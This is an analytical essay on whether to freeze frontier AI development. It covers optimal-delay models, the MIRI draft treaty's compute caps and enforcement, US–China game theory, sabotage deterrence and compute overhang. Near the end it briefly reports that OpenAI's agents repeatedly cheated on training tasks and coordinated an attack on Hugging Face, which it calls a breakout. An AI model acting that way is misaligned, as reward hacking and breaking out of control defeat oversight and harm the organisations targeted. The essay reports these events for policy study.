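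Supporters of a freeze can answer that killing people is worse than failing to save them. Many ethical traditions agree, though not all. Without that distinction, the argument from consent supports letting the public decide, and the public might decide to go ahead.

### Too much restraint costs less than too little

1. Nobody knows exactly how much restraint AI needs, so governments will get it wrong.
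2. Too much restraint delays the benefits of AI, while too little could kill everyone.
3. The second loss is far larger.
4. Therefore governments should err towards too much.

Grace made this argument in November 2026. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. She also thinks that badly designed rules will mostly slow AI down by accident, and that this is the less harmful kind of mistake.

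The argument compares expected losses. Let L be the loss from too little restraint, C the loss from too much, and q the chance that restraint is needed. Restraint has the lower expected loss if qL is greater than (1 − q)C, or equivalently, if q is greater than C/(C + L). If L is a hundred times C, a 1% chance of needing restraint is enough.

But C grows with the length of the freeze. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the generous assumption that superintelligence would have saved them all, L is about 133 times C for a one-year freeze, 13 times for ten years and less than 3 times for fifty. The required q rises from under 1% to about 7% and then 27%. So the asymmetry is strong for a short freeze and much weaker for a very long one, unless L also includes future generations.

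A more serious objection is that some bad rules make catastrophe more likely instead of just slowing AI development. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For instance, it might push AI work into secret military programmes or less careful countries, or leave behind a powerful enforcement system that a future government could abuse. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Mistakes like these belong on the more harmful side of Grace's comparison. Her argument is sound for rules that only cause delay, so whether it supports a freeze depends largely on how well governments design and enforce the rules.

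### When does another year of delay pay?

Suppose a freeze has lasted T years and a government must decide whether to extend it. Let m be the share of people who die each year from ordinary causes. Let p(T) be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers launch it after a delay of T years. A person alive today survives both the wait and the launch with probability

S(T) = e^(−mT) × (1 − p(T))

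Differentiating this shows that a longer delay improves the odds as long as

−p′(T) > m(1 − p(T))

The left side is how fast the risk from AI is falling. The right side is the background death rate, reduced slightly because some people who die while waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Superintelligence either kills everyone or puts an end to ordinary deaths.
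- Life after a successful launch is so long that the years people live before it hardly count.
- The background death rate stays the same during the delay.
- Everyone obeys the freeze, and it ends when it should.
- Somebody can estimate the risk and how fast it is falling.
- Only people alive now matter.

With m at 0.75% and p at 20%, the right side is 0.0075 × 0.8, or 0.006, so the risk has to fall by more than 0.6 percentage points a year for further delay to be worthwhile. During a year of delay, 60 million people die, but on average a fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe, so the net loss is 48 million lives. Cutting the chance of losing 8 billion people by 0.6 percentage points saves 48 million lives on average, which equals that loss.

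The government has to repeat the comparison as the risk changes. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk first falls by about 2 percentage points a year, more than three times the speed needed to justify waiting. The yearly reduction then shrinks along with the risk. After about 10.5 years, when the risk is 6.6%, the reduction is only just large enough to justify waiting, and from then on further delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

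### Bostrom's estimates

Bostrom uses a fuller version of this calculation that also counts the years people live before launch. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that limit would fall to 33%.

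He then allows for delay. Expected remaining life after a delay of t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p(t))/m₁

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The first term counts the years people live while waiting, and the second counts those they can expect afterwards. E(t) stops rising when −p′ equals m₀(1 − p) − m₁, which is the simpler rule above minus a small term. The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

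| Yearly cut in remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

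The longest finite delay in the full set is 58 years, for an initial risk of 99% that falls by only 0.1% of its current level each year. Most of the other finite delays are under ten years.

In some cases, these results depend heavily on what people value. If people care 3% less about each additional year into the future, the 8-month delay becomes 2.6 years and the 58-year delay becomes 825 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the 8-month case goes back to launching immediately. Bostrom's general finding of modest delays is therefore fairly reliable when safety research is quick, but not when the risk is high and progress is slow.

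Another version of the model separates the stage before developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, from the stage between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their research. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, the best plan even involves speeding up the first stage.

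If Bostrom is right, a freeze well before AGI would come at the wrong time. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom assumes the burst of safety progress without measuring it, and AISI's results give some reason to doubt that more capable systems are easier to study.

Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people alive now. He acknowledges this and notes that his 2003 work found that, if future people count too, even very long delays can be best when they make human extinction less likely. He also says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

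### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith considers leaving out future people "a morally glaring omission", and he applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. Humanity also faces a background risk from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, which safe superintelligence might reduce. He uses a figure of about 0.1% a year for this risk, or roughly 10% a century. For individuals, he uses the actual death rate of about 0.75%, not Bostrom's 2.5%.

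The next table uses the simpler rule to compare the three rates when AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its level each year.

| Background risk | Fall in AI risk needed at the start | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (Bostrom, individuals) | 2.0 points a year | 5 months | 19% |
| 0.75% a year (Carlsmith, individuals) | 0.6 points a year | 10.5 years | 6.6% |
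| 0.1% a year (Carlsmith, civilisation) | 0.08 points a year | 29 years | 0.9% |

Bostrom's own figure for the first row is 8 months, because he also counts the years people live while they wait.

Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, based on an average of 40 remaining years of life. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so Carlsmith's rate is closer to the truth for a delay of a few years. His rate becomes too low over longer delays, as today's population ages, so the best delay in the second row is probably somewhat shorter than 10.5 years. It is still years long, even though the calculation excludes future people.

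Carlsmith concludes that AI risk needs to fall by only between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year for delay to be worthwhile. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades.

Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year is a rough assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At 0.5%, the 29-year delay shrinks to 14 years. His biggest doubt is that the world could become more dangerous during a pause, for example if existing AI made biological weapons easier to produce. But if narrower AI tools reduced the background risk, or if the years after a successful launch were still dangerous, waiting would add less risk than the table implies.

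### Why speed matters more than the starting level

Delay helps only by reducing the risk, so a high risk does not by itself justify a long delay. Suppose the risk is 60% and nobody is making any progress on it. After ten more years it will still be 60%, and many people will have died in the meantime. If the risk is only 5% but halves every year, the first year of delay removes 2.5 percentage points, over three times what the formula requires at Carlsmith's individual death rate. If the risk is high and never falls, the question is whether to launch at all, and the formula can't settle that because it only covers whether to wait one more year.

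Faster progress in safety research can either lengthen or shorten the best delay. For an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom's best delay rises from zero to 9.4 years and then falls to 1.7 years as safety research speeds up. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and when it is very fast, the safety work is soon finished.

The starting risk still matters indirectly. If research removes a fixed share of the risk each year, a higher starting risk falls by more percentage points. When research removes a tenth of the risk each year, Bostrom's best delay therefore rises from 8 months at a starting risk of 20% to 9.4 years at 50%.

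The same reasoning counts against ending a freeze only when superintelligence is almost certainly safe. Carlsmith notes that some advocates would continue a pause even if the risk were 1% or less, or until someone produced a formal proof of safety. In the civilisation example, the best time to launch is after 29 years, at a risk of 0.9%. Getting the risk down to 0.1% would take another 21 years, which would remove about 0.8 percentage points of AI risk but expose humanity to about 2.1 points of risk from everything else.

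A very strict standard can still pass the test if safety research is fast or the background risk is very low. It may also make sense as a safety margin, because nobody can currently measure p(T) well and the companies that would estimate it have a financial interest in a low number. A regulator who suspects that the true risk is several times the official estimate might reasonably require a much lower estimate than the formula allows. But if the official estimate is right, the extra delay will lead to deaths that could have been avoided.

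All these calculations of delay assume that the freeze works. Carlsmith considers whether it would work the harder question, because an imperfect freeze changes the calculations as well as the politics. If one developer continues in secret, that developer decides when to launch, and safety research elsewhere lowers the risk only if the secret project uses it.

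## Could a freeze be enforced, and would rivals keep to it?

Supporters of a freeze need a way to find secret projects and a reason for governments not to start them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI wrote the most detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, with a commentary on most of the treaty's articles. The treaty would stay in force until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

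### What the draft treaty limits

The treaty counts training compute and chips. Its unit for chips is the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
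| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve it first |
| Small-scale training | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than 16 H100s' worth | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. A 100-day run on 10,000 fast chips would pass the first limit on its third day, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. People could keep using existing models, partly because nobody can recall weights companies have already published. The second limit is meant to stop anyone from improving those models much.

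The chip limit makes the training limits enforceable. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, working at half their top speed, could train a small model with 10²² FLOP in a week. It would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could get there in under 12 days.

### Finding and watching the chips

Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably find ones with 10,000. To find smaller clusters, governments would use compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the people who build data centres. Inspectors would also visit sites with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters, in case someone had converted one into a data centre.

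Under the researchers' timetable, governments would find clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. This doesn't match the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit. The researchers are also unsure how hard it would be to find clusters of about 1,000. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 1% of even the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, would be enough for a 12-day violation.

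New chips are easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing chip industry makes tracking harder, as the researchers acknowledge.

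Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. To check that nobody was training a new one, inspectors would install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to see if the results matched. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Chips exchange far more data during training than when answering questions, so connecting them with slow cables would mostly prevent training. Tamper-resistant locks inside the chips might eventually replace many of the inspectors, but the researchers thought these were two to five years away.

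This part of the plan relies on the researchers' 2025 assumption, now out of date, that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that if AI became able to automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control what people used models for, which would take more invasive monitoring. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI already speeds up that research considerably, so a treaty signed now would need to check what the chips were being used for, as well as whether they were training a model.

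### Restricting research

Limits on compute don't stop people from finding better methods, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover new ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Officials would allow some of this work under monitoring and ban the rest, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

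Enforcing a freeze would mean keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing, and Scher and colleagues have no good answer to that. They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but include the restrictions because they think their proposed treaty would fail without them.

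### Inspectors, vetoes and violators

A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose members would at first be the United States and China. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to visit the site and approve the run in writing. The Council could order a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

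However, the Council can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. To partly make up for this, the draft would let both countries keep their own intelligence operations, have everyone promise not to obstruct satellites and other remote monitoring, and allow whistleblowers and their families to get asylum abroad.

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then impose more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members would agree not to retaliate. Countries that never joined could also be targets. A country that wanted to leave would have to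 give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it started building superintelligence.

A member could attack without the Council's permission, and the Council would judge the attack afterwards, again by consensus. If the United States or China cheated and vetoed any response, the other's main remedy would be to attack a nuclear-armed country.

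The researchers also concede that the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They say the monitoring could help an authoritarian government, though they think an unregulated race to superintelligence would concentrate power more. They acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They estimated that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

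### Why a compute cap weakens

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models every year, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Genewein and colleagues used the same factor in 2026.

Suppose that today's best models use R times as much compute as the cap allows, and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. A model trained at the cap will match today's best after

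t = ln R / ln g

years. For a cap at one hundredth of frontier compute and a threefold yearly gain, this is 4.6/1.1, or about 4.2 years. The table shows how the answer changes with the cap and the pace of progress.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap at 1/10 of frontier compute | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (half the usual pace) | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 12.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
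| Ninefold (twice the usual pace) | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

A freeze could slow these gains. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and companies would have less reason to pay for research they couldn't use in a large model. If a freeze halved the pace, a cap would last twice as long. But the pace before the freeze may be well above threefold. Cotra's reasoning about METR's findings implies that software at Anthropic has been improving two to three times as fast as before, which would put that pace near or beyond the bottom row.

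If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two thirds every year, officials would have to cut the cap at the same rate to hold capability constant. The number of chips people could keep unmonitored would also have to fall that fast, from 16 to one in two and a half years. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is their main reason for restricting research.

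Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at once. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately after such a discovery. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

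### A game between two countries

Even perfect inspections would achieve little if governments preferred to race. Critics of a freeze often compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this comparison may be too pessimistic, because the winner of the race could die along with everyone else.

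In his example, a government thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, and a world its rival leads at v. If both hold back, the result is worth (1 + v)/2, halfway between the last two values.

If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, which is 0.45 + 0.45v. So the government should hold back whenever v is above about 0.11, and race only if it thinks living in a world led by its rival would be barely better than extinction.

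If the rival races, holding back is worth only 0.4v. Carlsmith gives no figures for a race between the two, but if each is equally likely to finish first, racing is worth 0.25 + 0.2v, which is more than 0.4v for any v up to 1. Each government should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone.

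| Outcome | Value if v = 0.5 | Value if v = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| The government races alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Only the rival races | 0.20 | 0.02 |

When v is 0.5, mutual restraint is the best outcome and neither side gains by cheating. When v is 0.05, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

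A stag hunt still requires trust. If v is 0.5, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. If v is 0.2, that threshold rises to 84%. Inspections can provide some of that confidence, but the governments that fear each other most need the most reliable inspections and are probably the least willing to allow them.

Carlsmith adds that if each country's project adds a separate danger, holding back might be best whatever the rival does. For example, if a race between the two raised the risk of extinction to 80%, racing would be worth 0.1 + 0.1v, and holding back would be better for any v above a third.

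False beliefs can make the situation worse than either game. A government that sees no risk of extinction values racing alone at 1 and mutual restraint at (1 + v)/2, so it races even if its rival doesn't. If it also expects to win, it prefers a race to a treaty and won't sign one, whereas both sides in a prisoner's dilemma would want an enforceable agreement. The more cautious government then has to race as well, even if its view of the risk is correct.

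If two governments each wrongly expect the other to race, both will race, and each will think it was right about the other. Carlsmith therefore thinks it matters whether politicians talk as if the other side is certain to cheat.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a more general model. Two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, sums up the paper's main point, that a missile mainly harms the enemy, while an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens the country that built it just as much.

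In the model, two countries each choose to race or pause. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so W measures how much winning matters. If the winner loses control, both get −C. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and one that paused has none. Racing also improves a country's odds of winning, but by less when there is more uncertainty, σ, about what building superintelligence would take.

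A country should pause if its rival pauses when

C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

C > sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here s is the chance that a winner who raced keeps control (85%), B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The table applies these formulas to two equally matched countries.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
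|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Winning matters less (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 both pause without needing to trust each other. Someone who thinks losing control means extinction would probably put this ratio far above 8.9, while someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident might put it below 1.6.

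In an unequal race, by contrast, if the leader would win 95% of the time when both countries make the same choice, it should pause whatever its rival does, because its lead is large enough to allow it. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the country behind should race against a pausing leader until C reaches 3.9, because racing is its only real chance of winning. An agreement would then have to offer the weaker country more than safety.

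The word "pause" makes the model look more favourable to a freeze than it is. In the model, a country that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. The choice is therefore between developing superintelligence quickly and developing it slowly with no risk. Under a real freeze, nobody would get the benefits in the meantime, and some risk would remain afterwards. The paper acknowledges other simplifications, including that the game is played only once, that there are only two countries and that they agree on C.

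They also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. Their evidence, mostly from 2023 and 2024, includes open letters, polls, the first AI safety summits and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. Their narrower conclusion that racing is not automatically in a country's interest is more convincing.

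### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments that won't sign a treaty might still stop each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described how in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), well before Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause. They expect that if one country tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because AI projects are fairly easy to damage, no country could count on finishing one, which should discourage all of them from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

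This approach has the advantage of needing no signatures or foreign inspectors. The MIRI draft relies on the same threat but adds rules about when to carry it out. Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

Critics think the arrangement would be unstable. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, but sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, so a government must act on a guess about an unfinished project. Suppose a government considers a rival's superintelligence as bad as nuclear war, and thinks bombing the project has a 20% chance of starting such a war. If its spies put the project's chance of success at 10%, it should wait, but if they say 30%, it should attack. AI experts' estimates often differ by more than those 20 percentage points.

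The threat of sabotage also gives countries a reason to hide their chips, spread them out or move them underground. That would make both sabotage and treaty inspections harder. Better algorithms add to the problem, because a project that needs fewer chips is a smaller target.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could provoke a preventive war. It criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win the race. He seemed to assume that the country could reach superintelligence before China attacked, and then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

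Sabotage has delayed dangerous programmes before. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But the programme continued, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to similar attacks.

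### China's response

China has already responded publicly to an American call for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported. He said that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked the American government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them.

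Two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Chinese state media went further and called the essay a Cold War strategy (The News International, 2026, *China state media slams Anthropic's AI slowdown call as 'Cold War' strategy*). President Trump had rejected a slowdown the day before Guo spoke, saying that the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins".

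China's response makes sense in Carlsmith's game even if its leaders take the risk of extinction seriously. Suppose China values an American-led world at 0.2 and an equal partnership at 0.6. Holding back is then worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, slightly more than the 0.5 it would get by racing alone. If the deal preserved America's lead and was worth only 0.4 to China, holding back would be worth 0.36, and China would do better to race. Chip restrictions may help the United States stay ahead, but combining them with a proposed slowdown makes the slowdown less attractive to China.

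It is unclear how hard China is racing. A commenter on *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that the race is mostly an American idea, and that Chinese policy documents emphasise cheap, widely used models and industrial robots. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

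The two governments have agreed on some smaller steps. In late September they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and the Chinese text says "AI". Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

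In November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement resembles the first steps towards the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which are joint declarations and secure communication channels. Countries would then give each other advance notice of their largest training runs, and later negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.

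## Would the world be safer when a freeze ended?

If the United States and China agreed to a freeze and kept to it, development would still restart one day under most proposals. Restarting would be safer than carrying on without a freeze only if the right things had changed in the meantime. Safety research, security and laws might all have improved. But unused chips and ideas would also have accumulated, and this overhang could allow a sudden jump in capability when the freeze ended.

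### How large would the jump be?

Suppose the last training run before a three-year freeze uses 10,000 chips for 100 days. The freeze covers large training runs but not chip factories, and the developer keeps buying chips to run its existing models. The number of chips it owns doubles every year and reaches 80,000. Researchers keep finding better training methods at half the usual pace, so by the end each unit of compute achieves 5.2 times as much. When the freeze ends, a 100-day run on all the chips uses 8 times as much compute as the last run before it. Including the better methods, its effective compute is 42 times as large.

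If effective compute normally grows about 11-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 42-fold growth takes about 18 months. The three-year freeze therefore delays AI by about 18 months, but developers then make 18 months of progress in a single step, with no intermediate models to learn from. The table shows how the size of the jump depends on what continues during the freeze.

| What continues | Growth in compute | Gain in efficiency | First new run compared with the last | Normal progress in one step |
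|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and research at full speed | 53-fold | 27-fold | About 1,400 times | 3 years |
| Chip stocks double yearly, research at half speed | 8-fold | 5.2-fold | 42 times | 18 months |
| No new chips, research at half speed | None | 5.2-fold | 5.2 times | 8 months |
| No new chips and no research | None | None | The same | None |

In the top row, the freeze leaves AI where it would have been anyway but gets there in one leap.

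Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. If OpenAI really spent two years unable to scale up pretraining, its sudden improvement in 2026 came partly from using stored ideas and compute all at once. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, while its other research continues. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. On that estimate, Anthropic will make up more than nine tenths of the lost time, though Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the delay's effect.

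### Ways to avoid a jump

Governments could limit chip production as well as training. That would be harder politically, because people also use these chips for games, graphics and science. An overhang of ideas would still remain unless governments also restricted research, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes. Even that draft treaty lets factories keep making AI chips if inspectors can monitor them, so the legal stockpile could still grow.

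Another option is to raise the cap in steps. If the freeze in the example ended with a cap equal to the size of the last run, better methods would still let developers produce a model equivalent to one trained with 5.2 times as much compute. To avoid any jump, the cap would have to start at about a fifth of the size of that run. If it then doubled every six months and methods improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year, close to the normal pace. With chip stocks still doubling every year, the cap would take more than five years to catch up with them, so developers would use up the overhang gradually.

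In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan describes a scenario in which the spare chips become an advantage. Compute doubles every six months, and a company normally spends half of it on making AI more capable. After a one-year freeze, the company has four times as much compute, so an eighth of it is enough to repeat the original schedule exactly, a year late. The rest can go to customers and safety research. If the company went back to using half, it would have four times as much research compute as before the freeze and, on Gan's assumptions, would progress twice as fast.

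Doing safety research first and then repeating the old schedule cuts the risk of catastrophe in this scenario from 75% to 8%. The inputs are judgments, mostly from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. But the example shows that a government can allow chips to be stockpiled and still prevent a jump, if it can control how the chips are used after the freeze.

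It is less clear how much danger a jump adds. Gan assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. On that assumption, a jump does harm mainly by leaving less time for safety research between levels. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in 2023, thought sudden jumps were the main source of catastrophic risk. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models to help check slightly stronger ones, but they lose that help if the next model is far ahead of any they have tested.

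Accumulating chips would also make the agreement harder to maintain. A second paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), describes a country six months behind the leader that secretly resumes development during a freeze. If it resumes at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier. If it resumes two years later, it has enough additional compute to catch up in less than six, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. More monitoring can make up for this until it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. If both sides verifiably spend the time on safety research, the agreement is worth more to them and can last about 25 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it can last 32.

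Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for 60 months, from 2035 to 2040, which is well beyond any of these limits. Gan's figures are illustrative. Slower growth in compute would give the countries longer, which makes limiting chip production more attractive than the size of the jump alone would suggest.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

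Belrose's other main objection was that a freeze would interrupt safety research, in which researchers watch a model misbehave, try a correction and see whether it helps. If governments had frozen AI in 2023, researchers could have tested their ideas only on GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers already controlled fairly well. She compared this with the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. They did mostly theoretical work, which she thought achieved little.

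That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the field was much smaller before 2020 and researchers in a freeze would keep the models they already had. But later events support her broader point, since some of the most informative failures have come from models much stronger than GPT-4. A freeze in 2023 would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it would also have kept researchers from learning how the agents coordinated it.

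A freeze now would leave researchers with far more to study. In its report on the incident, OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly cheated to complete tasks during training and that this behaviour led to the breakout, according to Tech Times UK. Researchers can investigate why this happened with the models they have, and they can also work on the decline in monitorability that AISI found.

A freeze could also start too early. Dwarkesh Patel asks, "Pause to do what?", and one purpose he would accept is making sure that AI systems are "capable enough to align their successors". That plan relies on AI to do some of the safety research, so a freeze that began before AI could do it would waste much of the time. Current models can probably do part of this work. Dario Amodei thinks they already make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago, though Gan points out that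 a regulator can't rely on this estimate.

Some useful work doesn't require stronger models. Anthropic said it was using its six-week pause in pretraining mainly to improve the alignment of its next model and the security around its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a company that pauses should move its capability researchers to alignment and product work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a much longer moratorium, says societies could use the time to prepare for job losses and new weapons.

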